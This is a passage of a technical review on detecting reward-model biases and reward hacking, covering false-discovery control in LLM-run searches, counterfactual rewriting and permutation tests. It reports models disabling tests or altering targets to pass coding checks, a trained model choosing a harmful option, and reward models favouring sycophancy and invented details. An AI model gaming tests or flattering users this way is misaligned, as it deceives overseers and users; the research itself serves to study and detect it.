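eBH has less power than ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg. To reach an e-value of 200 in one test with κ = 0.2, a candidate needs p ≈ 0.0002. With the same target and 20 candidates, Benjamini–Hochberg would accept a single discovery at p = 0.005. For four discoveries, the thresholds are about 0.001 for eBH and 0.02 for Benjamini–Hochberg. Madras and colleagues mostly use a "boosted" version of eBH, which recovers some of the lost power by scaling up the e-values when their distribution under the null hypothesis is known.

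### How often are LLM-driven searches wrong?

Madras and colleagues also measured how many false discoveries LLMs make when they search for patterns in another model's behaviour without a statistical test. They tried five search methods based on earlier work and gave each the same number of queries to the model under study. In the text tasks, the LLMs looked for dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and for topics on which it answers without hedging words. The image tasks were about the colour of cats, whether people appear right-handed, and whether a model can complete a symmetrical pattern.

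The table gives the average estimated FDR for each method, first as it stands and then with eBH at a target of 10%.

| Search method | Text | Images | Text, with eBH | Images, with eBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about its own behaviour | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Spread queries evenly over fixed categories | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Query fewer categories, several times each | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
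| Choose adversarial queries in response to earlier answers | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Investigate over several rounds with a research log | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

The paper summarises the rates without eBH as roughly 40% to 95%, but they varied a great deal with the LLM that ran the search. On the recipe task, the adversarial method had an FDR of 83% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 8% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The research-log method had a lower FDR with Gemini (19%) than with Claude (45%). A low rate in one set-up is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another.

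Some of the claims were badly wrong. One search about GPT Image 2's abilities produced the claim that its accuracy at completing symmetrical patterns fell well below 90% for dense or complicated designs. In a follow-up test of such designs, the model succeeded 99 times out of 100.

To add eBH, the researchers let each method search with half of its queries and used the other half to test what it had found. True discoveries fell by 36% on average. For the research-log method on text tasks, the number of claims per run fell from 7.5 to 3.2, while the number that replicated fell only from 4.0 to 3.0. Most investigators would accept that trade. Part of the loss comes from giving the search only half of the queries, rather than from eBH's strict thresholds.

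The FDR stayed above the 10% target in some image tasks, most clearly when the search relied on the model's account of itself. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of these claims were too vague to test properly. The eBH guarantee covers errors due to chance, but not errors that arise when a loosely worded claim is interpreted differently in the test and its replication.

### Adding candidates without paying for unused ones

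The eBH proof treats K as a constant, so investigators have to choose it before the search begins. If an agent has 900 queries and uses 30 in each round, it could test up to 30 candidates, so the safe choice is K = 30. But it may spend several rounds on each promising candidate and test only ten. The thresholds are then three times as high as they would be with K = 10.

Using the final count is unsafe if the agent has seen the e-values. Suppose a harmless candidate reaches an e-value of 45 by luck. An agent seeking discoveries could then stop proposing candidates to keep K small and the threshold low. K would tend to be smallest when a harmless candidate had been lucky, so the proof would no longer hold.

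DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, restricts the agent so that it can use the final count after all. Each round has four steps:

1. An LLM chooses an open candidate or proposes a new one. For a new candidate, it fixes the statistical test before collecting any data.
2. A separate LLM call, which has not seen any earlier results, writes a batch of new queries.
3. The model under study responds, and the test produces a p-value. DISCO converts it to an e-value and multiplies it by the candidate's running total.
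4. DISCO freezes the candidate if its total has reached 50 or if it has had three rounds. A frozen candidate gets no more data.

The LLM that chooses candidates receives only a label for each one, saying whether the evidence is weak (a total below 0.99), moderate, or strong (50 or more), and not the model's responses or the exact e-values. It has to abandon the weak candidates. It can still learn from the labels that, say, claims about complicated dishes tend to succeed. But totals of 5 and 45 are both labeled moderate, so the exact value cannot influence how many more candidates it proposes. When the queries run out, DISCO applies eBH with K equal to the number of candidates it tested.

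Freezing makes the remaining risk calculable. Before the search starts, the guarantee is

FDR ≤ α × A + K_max × H.

A is the expected e-value of a harmless candidate that stays below the freezing limit, H is the probability that a harmless candidate reaches the limit, and K_max is the largest possible number of candidates. The researchers estimate A and H by simulation. With a target of 5%, at most 30 candidates, κ = 0.5 and a freezing limit of 200, A is about 1 and H is 0.00006, so the bound is 5.2%. With κ = 0.2 and a limit of 50, H rises to 0.0026 and the bound to about 12%. The investigator can compensate by running eBH at a stricter level.

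For the experiments with language and image models, they used a bound calculated after each run, which is usually tighter. It controls the FDR provided no harmless candidate has reached the freezing limit. They estimate that this holds about 97% of the time, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than ordinary eBH's.

The proof needs two further assumptions. First, the p-values of harmless candidates must follow a known distribution, which investigators can arrange for most standard tests by adding a little randomness. Without this assumption, a bound still holds, but when the limit is 50 and there are 30 possible candidates, it would allow an FDR of 70% at a 10% target. Second, the model's response must depend only on the current query. A fixed model without memory meets this assumption, but a model might not if it carries information over from earlier conversations or if its developers update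 it during the search.

DISCO found an average of 7.1 true patterns per run on text tasks and 6.9 on image tasks. The fairest comparison is with a method that searches in rounds in the same way but fixes K in advance, which found 4.4 and 4.1. The estimated FDR was 1% or less for both methods on both task types. This is far below the permitted 10%, so there may be room for a less conservative method.

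Hiding the results from the agent did not seem to make the search less effective. The DISCO figures average over two versions. One shows the agent the exact e-values and the model's responses but has a weaker bound. On text tasks, the version with hidden results found 8.9 true patterns and the other found 5.3. On image tasks, the two found almost the same number.

A much simpler rule also did well. It declares a discovery as soon as a candidate's e-value passes 10, with no adjustment for the number of candidates. It found 7.9 true patterns on text tasks and 5.9 on image tasks, with an estimated FDR of 1%. But in simulations where real patterns were rare, its FDR exceeded the target, while DISCO's stayed within it. The simpler rule probably worked on the real tasks because the LLMs proposed many true candidates. An investigator who doesn't know whether that will happen has good reason to prefer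 DISCO for its guarantee.

### Estimating the false discovery rate by replication

In the simulations, the researchers knew which patterns were real. This isn't known for actual models, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate every discovery with 100 new queries. Counting a discovery as false whenever its replication gives p > 0.05 would mislabel some real discoveries, because 100 queries will often miss a small real effect.

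They mainly used the *Storey estimator* instead. A harmless candidate is equally likely to have any p-value from 0 to 1, so about half should have p-values above 0.5. Real effects rarely produce values that high. Doubling the number of discoveries with replication p-values above 0.5 therefore estimates the number of false ones. If two out of ten discoveries are above 0.5, the estimate is four false discoveries, or 40%. The estimate is too high if many claims get the direction of the effect wrong, because their p-values will be close to 1 and each will count double. On average, the two approaches mostly agreed.

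Replication catches findings that were due to chance, but it can repeat a systematic mistake. The LLM that made a discovery also wrote the queries for its replication and set up the automated scoring. If it wrote unusually simple queries about one kind of dish both times, the pattern would replicate even if it didn't hold for ordinary requests. The researchers acknowledge that a finding may not generalise beyond one way of generating prompts.

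The two text tasks involve length and hedging, which are also candidate proxies, but the experiments did not study reward hacking. They tested when a finished model writes more words or hedges less, not whether a reward had encouraged this at the expense of good answers. An agent could use the same procedure to search for proxies in a reward model, with batches of counterfactual pairs and each p-value computed from the differences in score. The proof does not rule this out, but the 36% loss under eBH and the gains from DISCO may be quite different for reward models.

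## When a proxy passes the test, is it the right explanation?

A candidate proxy can pass a strict correction for multiple testing, replicate on new prompts and still be the wrong explanation. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to list formatting, and long responses contain more lists. Longer responses will then score higher in any large sample of ordinary responses, so a test of length will keep coming out positive. The association is real, but length doesn't cause the higher scores. The correction can't remove this error because it only limits errors due to chance.

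The name given to a proxy matters because developers act on it, and a fix aimed at one feature can affect others that correlate with it. For example, the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested also affected confidence and accuracy.

### Length, formatting and citations together

Imagine 400 pairs of ordinary responses, with both responses in a pair answering the same prompt. For each pair, an investigator records the difference in score and the differences in length, formatting and citation count, measured in standard deviations. Any two of the three feature differences have a correlation of 0.6, but only formatting affects the score.

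| Feature | Effect when tested alone | Effect with the other two held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.18 (p = 0.0004) | 0.02 (p = 0.77) |
| Formatting | 0.29 (p < 0.0001) | 0.30 (p < 0.0001) |
| Citation count | 0.16 (p = 0.002) | −0.03 (p = 0.66) |

Tested alone, all three features would pass a Bonferroni correction for seven tests. The last column comes from a regression that includes all of them:

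score difference = b₁ × length + b₂ × formatting + b₃ × citations + error.

Each coefficient estimates how the score changes with one feature when the other two stay the same, and only formatting still predicts the score. Length looked important because responses one standard deviation longer have, on average, 0.6 standard deviations more formatting. That extra formatting adds 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 points to the predicted score.

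To separate the features' effects, regression needs some pairs in which the features don't vary together. If the correlations were 0.95 instead of 0.6, the standard error for formatting would rise from 0.07 to 0.18, and an effect of 0.30 would no longer be significant. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,170 pairs instead of 160.

Measurement error can also make the wrong proxies pass the test. If random error made up 30% of the variance in the formatting measure, the regression would only partly control for formatting. Length and citation count would then each appear to have an effect of about 0.05 points, and with 10,000 pairs both effects would be statistically significant.

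The biggest limitation is that investigators can control only for what they have measured. If well-formatted answers are also more complete, and nobody measured completeness, the analysis will attribute the effect of completeness to formatting. Lamparth and colleagues describe such coefficients as associational, not causal. The coefficients can also change with the reward model, the list of features or the data.

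Features can also be related in ways an investigator wouldn't guess. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. On data like these, a reward model that favours approval could appear to favour brevity.

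It also matters whether the comparison is within prompts or across them. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Across the whole dataset, it reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, the four newer models all ended up with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before the correction. Training and selection compare responses to the same prompt, so the dataset-wide result was misleading. Using differences within pairs, as in the example above, avoids this problem.

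Regression is especially difficult with text because the same words carry both the feature of interest and everything the investigator wants to hold fixed. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) show in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* that this badly biases simple estimates. They propose *covariate residualisation*, which is related to regression with controls. Residualising means subtracting the part of one quantity that another can predict and analysing what is left.

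### Rewriting one feature at a time

With counterfactual pairs, researchers don't need to list everything to hold fixed, because the rewriter is supposed to change one feature and leave the rest alone, including features nobody thought to measure. In practice, every edit also changes other features.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and Goldberg (2026) changed only the patient's gender in questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 14.9% of the model's predictions changed. They argue that this doesn't show a special sensitivity to gender, because any edit also changes the surface wording, and wording alone can change a prediction. They propose paraphrasing the same text, matching the size of the edit, and testing whether the targeted edit has a larger effect than the paraphrase. This method can still detect small biases. On a task of classifying people's occupations from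 their biographies, they found a clear gender bias in a consistent direction.

The same control would work for a reward model. If adding a list raises the score by 0.40 points and a paraphrase of similar size raises it by 0.30, the list itself may account for only 0.10.

Another safeguard is to ask for the smallest possible edit. Wang and colleagues told their rewriters to preserve the length, style and tone of each response, and not to correct mistakes unless the new feature required it. GPT-5 mini then scored the edits from 1 to 10, with 10 meaning that only the target feature had changed. At least 95% of each rewriter's edits scored 9 or 10. The researchers also gave an LLM pairs of responses and had it identify which feature the rewriter had added. About 93% of its answers were essentially right. These results are encouraging, although GPT-5 mini was also one of the three rewriters, so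 it scored its own edits.

Using several rewriters helps separate the effect of a feature from one rewriter's habits. The table shows how much four features raised Skywork-V2-8B's scores when different models made the edits. Wang and colleagues' test for the reward model required support from only two of the three rewriters, and all four features passed.

| Feature added | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
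|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a mental health professional if the topic causes distress | +2.80 | +3.20 | +2.46 |
| Encourages a believer in a conspiracy theory to gather evidence | +1.73 | +2.08 | −0.17 |
| Describes mistakes that get people caught | +1.87 | +1.57 | +0.12 |
| Offers a silent or natural-sound version of each TikTok idea | +3.06 | +2.01 | +0.01 |

The result for the mental health suggestion is convincing because all three rewriters produced similar effects. But Grok's edits had no positive effect when the feature was encouragement to gather evidence. Grok probably did add the feature, since an LLM check found it in 99.9% of the rewritten responses. The reward model may instead have favoured something else that the other two rewriters added, or a particular way of phrasing the encouragement.

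Agreement between rewriters is still limited evidence, because they may share stylistic habits. Each may also leave traces of its own style in the text. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response was of each of ten language models, compared with the others. Every reward model they tested gave scores that correlated with similarity to at least some of the ten, at 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. An edit could therefore raise the score just by making the text sound more like a language model whose style the reward model scores higher.

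When a text contained more than one suspected shortcut, *UNMASK* by default had an LLM remove all of them together, then credited the effect to each feature that had been removed. A harmless feature that often appears alongside a real shortcut could therefore pass the test.

### Rewriting twice

RATE, the method that Reber and colleagues developed, deals with the unwanted changes by putting them on both sides of the comparison. For a short response, it works as follows:

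1. A rewriter makes the response longer and changes nothing else.
2. The rewriter makes that longer version shorter again.
3. The reward model scores both rewritten versions, and the investigator subtracts the short one's score from the long one's.

If a response starts out long, the rewriter shortens it and then lengthens the shortened version. Whether the original was long or short, only the two rewrites are compared. If the rewriter always fixes spelling, both rewrites have correct spelling, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

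Reber and colleagues tested this by measuring how starting with a vowel affects a film review's score. It should have no effect. They added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with "Great" but also fixed the typos, despite instructions to change nothing else, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. When GPT-4o changed the opening back to "It was great", the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites correctly gave an effect of zero. Over the whole dataset, RATE's estimate, which compares two rewrites, stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the error in the single-rewrite estimate grew.

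The same thing happens with ordinary text. One answer about shooter games, written without capital letters, scored 0.117 with ArmoRM. A longer rewrite scored 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite scored 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite would attribute 0.038 points to length, while comparing the two rewrites attributes 0.007. Across the eight randomly chosen examples that Reber and colleagues print from this dataset, the average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect, but they show how much of an apparent preference for length can come from the rewriter tidying up the text.

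In the researchers' full results for several leading reward models, simple comparisons also gave much larger effects of length than RATE did. The researchers suggest that the well-known "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was an attempt to remove several biases, including length bias, from another model. By RATE's estimates, it had improved less than it seemed to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

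To save money, Wang and colleagues mostly used a single rewrite, comparing each edited response with the unedited original. They could do this because the sampled responses rarely contained the features they were testing. But some of the originals came from models with only 1 to 3 billion parameters, so there was plenty for a stronger rewriter to tidy. The researchers told the rewriters to leave mistakes alone, but the typo experiment suggests that such instructions don't always work. A second rewrite is fairly cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice.

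One of the two assumptions behind RATE's guarantee is that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typos meets this assumption if the rewriter does it both when lengthening and when shortening. Adding information probably doesn't, because a rewriter tends to add facts when lengthening a response and remove them when shortening it. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who also used the double rewrite, the short response lists three benefits of exercise in one plain sentence. The long version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, mentions cortisol, and says that people "may experience" the benefits. It differs in detail, jargon and hedging as well as length, and a second rewrite that shortened it would probably remove much of this material.

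The other assumption is that the effects are additive, meaning that the feature changes the reward by the same amount whether or not the unwanted changes are present. Suppose citations raise a reward model's score only in well-spelled answers. RATE would compare two rewrites with corrected spelling and find that citations raise the score, although they don't in the badly spelled originals.

Some features also don't apply to some texts. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a neutral question about whether someone wanted their folded clothes to be the same size or perfectly square. After two rewrites, the options were "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". No method can estimate a feature's effect from edits like these, so investigators have to read some of the pairs themselves.

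### The same feature in different topics

Even a clean estimate is an average over the prompts tested. In Wang and colleagues' tests of Skywork-V2-8B, adding a list made almost no difference to the score on a broad mixture of prompts (0.02 points, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.16) but raised it by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides. The claim that lists raise the model's scores would therefore be right for how-to guides but wrong in general.

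An average effect near zero can hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose how-to guides made up a fifth of a mixture and lists raised their scores by 2.30 points. An overall effect of 0.02 points would then mean that lists lowered scores by an average of 0.55 points in the rest of the mixture.

The preference for triple spaces between words shows such cancellation in real data. Wang and colleagues discovered it in questions about political opinions, then measured it in all 20 of their topics, with 240 observations per topic. These are eight of the results.

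| Topic | Effect of triple spaces on the score |
|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| How-to guides | +0.25 |
| School maths | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
| Explaining a scientific concept | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

The model clearly rewarded triple spaces in 11 topics and clearly penalised them in seven. The average effect over all 20 topics was only 0.07 points, so an investigator who tested triple spaces on an even mixture of these topics would probably have dismissed them as harmless.

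A description can also be too narrow. On questions about made-up events, the search by Wang and colleagues found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses with short, unsourced quotations from a named official or agency. Adding one raised the score by 1.10 to 1.29 points, depending on the rewriter. The researchers suspected a more general preference for invented details, so they wrote that description by hand and tested it. Adding invented details raised the score by 2.52 points, and the LLM judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time. The researchers warn that a description from their search may cover only a special case of a broader bias, or may name a different feature that usually accompanies the one the model rewards.

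A broader explanation might also account for several of the results on conspiracy theories. The reward model gave higher scores to responses that praised the user's vigilance, suggested a mental health professional, or encouraged gathering evidence. In two of the three printed examples of the mental health suggestion, the original response is little more than "I can't help with that." Adding the suggestion to that sentence takes it from 5 words to 18. The reward model may give bare refusals low scores and raise the score when almost any sentence is added. Adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length would test this. If the score rose just as much, all three findings would probably have this same explanation.

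### Rewarded or penalised?

An investigator can identify the right feature but misjudge the direction of its effect. In the maths experiment by Fein and colleagues, DeBERTa, the older model, did no better than chance until the correct answers were padded, but padding made several newer models more likely to choose a wrong answer.

Those newer models would have passed a one-sided test for a preference for length. A simple correlation could have been even more misleading. The scores of one of those models, Skywork-Llama-8B, correlated positively with length (0.27) on the more varied tasks of RewardBench 2. A developer who relied on that number might add a length penalty to a model that already penalises long answers too heavily, at least in maths.

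The penalty may not be entirely about length, either. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the padding, so some of it may have been clumsy or confusing. Fein and colleagues also found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that separated padded answers from concise ones. Removing it reduced the gap between the two kinds of answer, but the direction could capture any difference between them, not just length. For DeBERTa, at least, it does seem to represent length on other data, because removing it lowered the correlation between the model's scores and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07.

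### When people share the preference

A reward model may favour a feature because the feature makes responses better. To check for this, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' preferences with people's on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used 100 queries per feature and took the majority view of three people on each pair of responses. They measured how often a model chose the response with more of the feature, and how often its choice differed from the majority's, which they call "miscalibration".

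Reward models chose the response with list formatting 89.5% of the time, the strongest preference in the study, but they disagreed with people on only about 15% of those pairs because people usually preferred the list too. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with people on more than half the pairs. An investigator who ranked the features by the strength of the models' preference would have put list formatting first, even though it was the feature on which the models and people disagreed least.

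The disagreement rates need some care, because they depend on how often each side chooses the feature. If a model and the human majority each preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on

2 × 0.895 × 0.105 ≈ 19%

of pairs. The actual rate of about 15% is only slightly lower. It shows that models and people both like lists, but it is weak evidence that they agree about when a list helps. For jargon, the reward models chose the more technical version 47.5% of the time and people chose it 20.9% of the time. Unrelated choices at those rates would produce disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so the models were no better than chance at predicting which technical versions people would like. They also did not favour jargon in absolute terms. They just penalised it much less than people did.

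The human judgements were noisy as well. The agreement rates that Bharadwaj and colleagues report imply that all three judges chose the same response in about 42% of the formatting pairs but only 16% of the length pairs, leaving out ties and three-way splits. If three people each picked one of two responses at random, they would all agree 25% of the time. The judges could also call a tie, which makes full agreement rarer. When the vote on length is this close, a model that disagrees with the majority is not necessarily wrong. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at about 57%, but those judges were the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

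The results for the vagueness pairs also have another possible explanation. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the specific response is ordinary prose, and the vague one is a series of points with labels such as "Data Utilization". The reward model preferred the vague one, but it may have been rewarding the format.

Correcting a preference that people share can make a reward model worse. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on examples in which the worse response had more of a given feature. This reduced disagreement with people by 17 percentage points for jargon, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for formatting. The 95% confidence interval for the formatting change runs from −5.4 to 14.9 points, so the rise could be due to chance.

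Human preference is itself an imperfect guide to the intended objective, because people can like wrong answers. When a question has a correct answer, investigators can test against that instead. Fein and colleagues did this for agreement with the user, using questions that each reward model could answer correctly when the user offered no opinion. When the user suggested the right answer, the models favoured agreeing in 60% to almost 100% of cases, which is what developers would want. When the user suggested a wrong answer, they still did so in 24% to 63% of cases. Only this second result is evidence of a flaw, and averaging over both kinds of question would obscure it. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the preference for agreement inside the models, they could not reduce agreement with wrong answers without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

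## How can a pursued proxy be told from ordinary error in the trained model?

A bias in a reward model leads to reward hacking only if the language model trained on it learns to exploit the bias. This doesn't always happen, because training can only reinforce kinds of response that the language model already produces at least occasionally. So an investigator who has found a proxy in the reward still has to test the language model.

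### Rewarded but not learned

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how far training shifts a model towards a rewarded feature. If a share p of the starting model's responses to a prompt have the feature, and training reaches its optimum, that share changes by

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here m₁ is the average of e^(score/β) among responses with the feature, m₀ is the average among those without it, and Z is the average among all responses. If the starting model never produces the feature, p is zero and stays at zero, no matter how large the reward is.

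In the length example, a gap of 0.15 points with β at 0.05 multiplied the odds of the longer response by about 20. The same gap would have very different effects on common and rare features.

| Share of responses with the feature before training | After training |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 0% | 0% |

Real training algorithms learn only from the responses they sample, so they may hardly ever reward a feature that appears once in 10,000 responses.

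*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models an easy way to cheat. The task was to combine some numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The models could edit both the file that held the problem and the file that held the test. Only two learned to pass the test without solving the problem, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to be cheats. Several then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and one eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. The loophole was the same throughout, so an investigator could not have determined which models exploited it from knowing about it alone.

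The models also cheated in different ways. Khalifa and colleagues examined two of the cheating models and found that one always disabled the test, while the other always changed the target number to one it could reach. The candidate proxy "edits the test file" would match every cheat by one model and none by the other, although both were pursuing the same proxy, passing the test.

### Two predictions

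If a model is pursuing a proxy, its errors lean towards that proxy and shift with it when an investigator varies it. Neither should happen if the model is miscalibrated, because its errors then favour no particular proxy.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) planted a proxy simple enough to check both predictions. They trained small models on multiple-choice maths questions whose correct answer was always option A. Every rewarded answer was correct, but a model could earn the reward either by solving the problem or by simply choosing A. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in a random position.

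Qwen2.5-1.5B got 26% of these questions right, compared with 67% for a version trained with shuffled positions. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish it from a model that can't do the maths, since random guessing among four options would score about the same. However, random guesses would be spread across the options, and this model chose A 99% of the time. In 29% of its responses, the written reasoning reached the correct number before the model picked a wrong option.

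To check the second prediction, Mishra and colleagues gave the model a choice between a harmful action and honest work, and sampled 50 answers for each order of the options. It chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. The version trained with shuffled positions almost never chose it in either order. The test used a single prompt and the most susceptible model, but the options were worded the same in both orders, so a preference for harm can't explain the difference.

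### A long list will fit almost any set of errors

Mishra and colleagues knew which proxy to look for. An investigator with a list of candidates has to find the one that best fits the errors, and that candidate can fit well by chance.

Suppose a model has answered 40 questions badly, and the investigator compares each bad answer with a good reference answer. An error matches a proxy, such as length, if the bad answer has more of it than the reference does. Suppose also that if the model is merely inaccurate, each error has a 50% chance of matching a given proxy. Such a model would average 20 matches per proxy, and the probability of 26 or more would be 4%, which would be significant for a single planned test. But with 20 independent proxies, there is a 56% chance that at least one would match 26 or more errors by chance.

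| Matches out of 40 | Chance for one proxy | Chance for the best of 20 independent proxies | Chance for the best of 20 in four groups of identical proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 or more | 4% | 56% | 15% |
| 28 or more | 0.8% | 15% | 3% |
| 30 or more | 0.1% | 2% | 0.4% |

With 20 independent proxies, the best one needs 30 matches to be significant at the 5% level. A proxy that truly matches 70% of errors has an 81% chance of reaching 26 matches but only a 31% chance of reaching 30. Restoring the power to about 80% would take roughly twice as many errors.

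The last column shows the effect of correlation. If the 20 proxies fall into four groups of five, and the proxies within each group always agree, there are effectively only four tests, and 28 matches are enough. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tests would still require 30. Real proxies fall somewhere between these extremes, and nobody knows in advance where.

### Shuffling the errors

The *Westfall–Young permutation test* estimates the significance threshold from the data. It is closely related to the Romano–Wolf procedure but shuffles outcomes instead of resampling prompts.

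1. For every answer, record whether it was an error and whether it has each of the 20 features.
2. Test each feature separately for whether it is more common among the errors than among the other answers. Note the smallest p-value, which belongs to the best-fitting proxy.
3. Shuffle the 40 "error" labels at random among the 4,000 answers. Leave each answer's features as they are.
4. Repeat all 20 tests on the shuffled data and note the smallest p-value again.
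5. Do this 9,999 times. The adjusted p-value for the best-fitting proxy is

(1 + number of shuffles with a smallest p-value at least as small as the real one) / (1 + number of shuffles).

Shuffling breaks any link between the features and the errors, so the shuffled data show how well the best of these 20 proxies fits by luck. If the proxies are independent and the best one matches 26 errors in the original data, the best proxy will match at least 26 in about 5,600 of the 10,000 shuffles, which gives an adjusted p-value of about 0.56.

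The shuffle preserves correlations between features because each answer keeps its own features. If long answers also contain many lists in the real data, they still do after the shuffle, so length and formatting still tend to succeed or fail together. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement*, a method for analysing brain scans, shuffles complete images for the same reason.

*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) shows that the Westfall–Young threshold approaches the best possible one when there are many tests, correlations stay within small groups, and few effects are real. The paper also explains that the family-wise error rate is controlled, no matter which candidates are real, if each test uses only the error labels and its own feature. A regression that adjusts length for formatting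 doesn't meet this condition.

The shuffle also accounts for the model's usual habits. If the model's correct answers are longer than the reference 65% of the time, 26 long answers among 40 errors is the expected number and not evidence that the model is pursuing length. However, the test will miss padding if the model pads right and wrong answers equally. Comparing its answers with those of the starting model would reveal the padding.

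Another problem is that hard questions may produce both longer answers and more errors. Length would then correlate with errors even if the model did not pursue length. Shuffling the error labels across all 4,000 answers assumes that every answer was equally likely to be an error, which would be false in this case. The investigator can instead collect several answers to each question and shuffle the labels only among answers to the same question.

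### Moving the proxy

Even with a very small adjusted p-value, the best-fitting proxy may only be correlated with the one the model pursues. A new experiment that varies the best-fitting proxy gives much stronger evidence.

Suppose that proxy is approval. The investigator writes new questions, each with one correct answer and two wrong ones. In every prompt, the user favours one of the wrong answers, chosen by coin flip. If the user's opinion has no influence, on average half of the model's wrong answers will match the user's.

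That figure of one half was an assumption for the original 40 errors, but here the coin guarantees it, however hard the question is and whatever other features the answers have, measured or not. The experiment also tests only one proxy, on errors that were not used to choose it. A result of 26 matches out of 40, which was very weak evidence when it came from the best of 20 proxies, would now have a p-value of 0.04.

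This would show that the model follows the user's opinion, but not that the reward taught it to, since the starting model may already have done so. Running the same experiment on the starting model, or on one trained with a different reward, helps to tell whether the reward is responsible.

If the suspected proxy is passing tests, an investigator can check for it by making the tests incorrect. A correct program will then fail, so a model that keeps passing is probably storing the expected outputs or ending the program before the tests run. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect test cases to train models to hack, but the same idea works for diagnosis.

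Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses training documents to vary something more general, the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards.

### Biases planted in the reward

To see how a model picks up a bias during training, it helps to know exactly what the bias is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a reward that comes from an LLM judge. The judge scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge looks only for one planted feature, and the training reward is

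reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

The researchers recorded the two parts separately, so they could see whether the model was improving at the task or just collecting the bonus. The four features they planted were particular words, a tone with friendly or blessing phrases, self-praise, and a rigid output format. They tried each on a set of instruction-following tasks and a set of health questions, for a total of eight training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

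The model learned the planted feature in six of the eight runs. It did not learn the friendly tone on instruction-following tasks or the rigid format on health questions. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the model to discover in time, an explanation that fits the formula from Shapira and colleagues.

In the other six runs, the features took hold at very different times. The researchers dated the start of hacking to the step at which the bonus made up a noticeable part of the average reward and the feature was common among high-scoring responses. Because any cut-off is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of cut-offs and used the most frequent result.

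| Tasks | Planted feature | Step at which hacking began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Friendly tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Rigid format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with success at the task during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that successful responses were more likely than failed ones to have the feature. Within each set of tasks, the model adopted features with higher odds ratios sooner. One explanation is that training on the real task reinforces features that accompany success, which makes them more common and gives the model more chances to discover the bonus. Self-praise tended to accompany failure, so the ordinary reward discouraged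 it for a long time.

If the odds ratio were unrelated to timing, both sets of three would still fall into this order by chance one time in 36, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. The odds ratios are also rather unstable. The ratio for the rigid format was 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60.

How fast a feature spreads once it takes hold seems to depend on how easily the model can produce it. When asked directly, the model produced the rigid format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread much more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses.

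### Testing at one checkpoint

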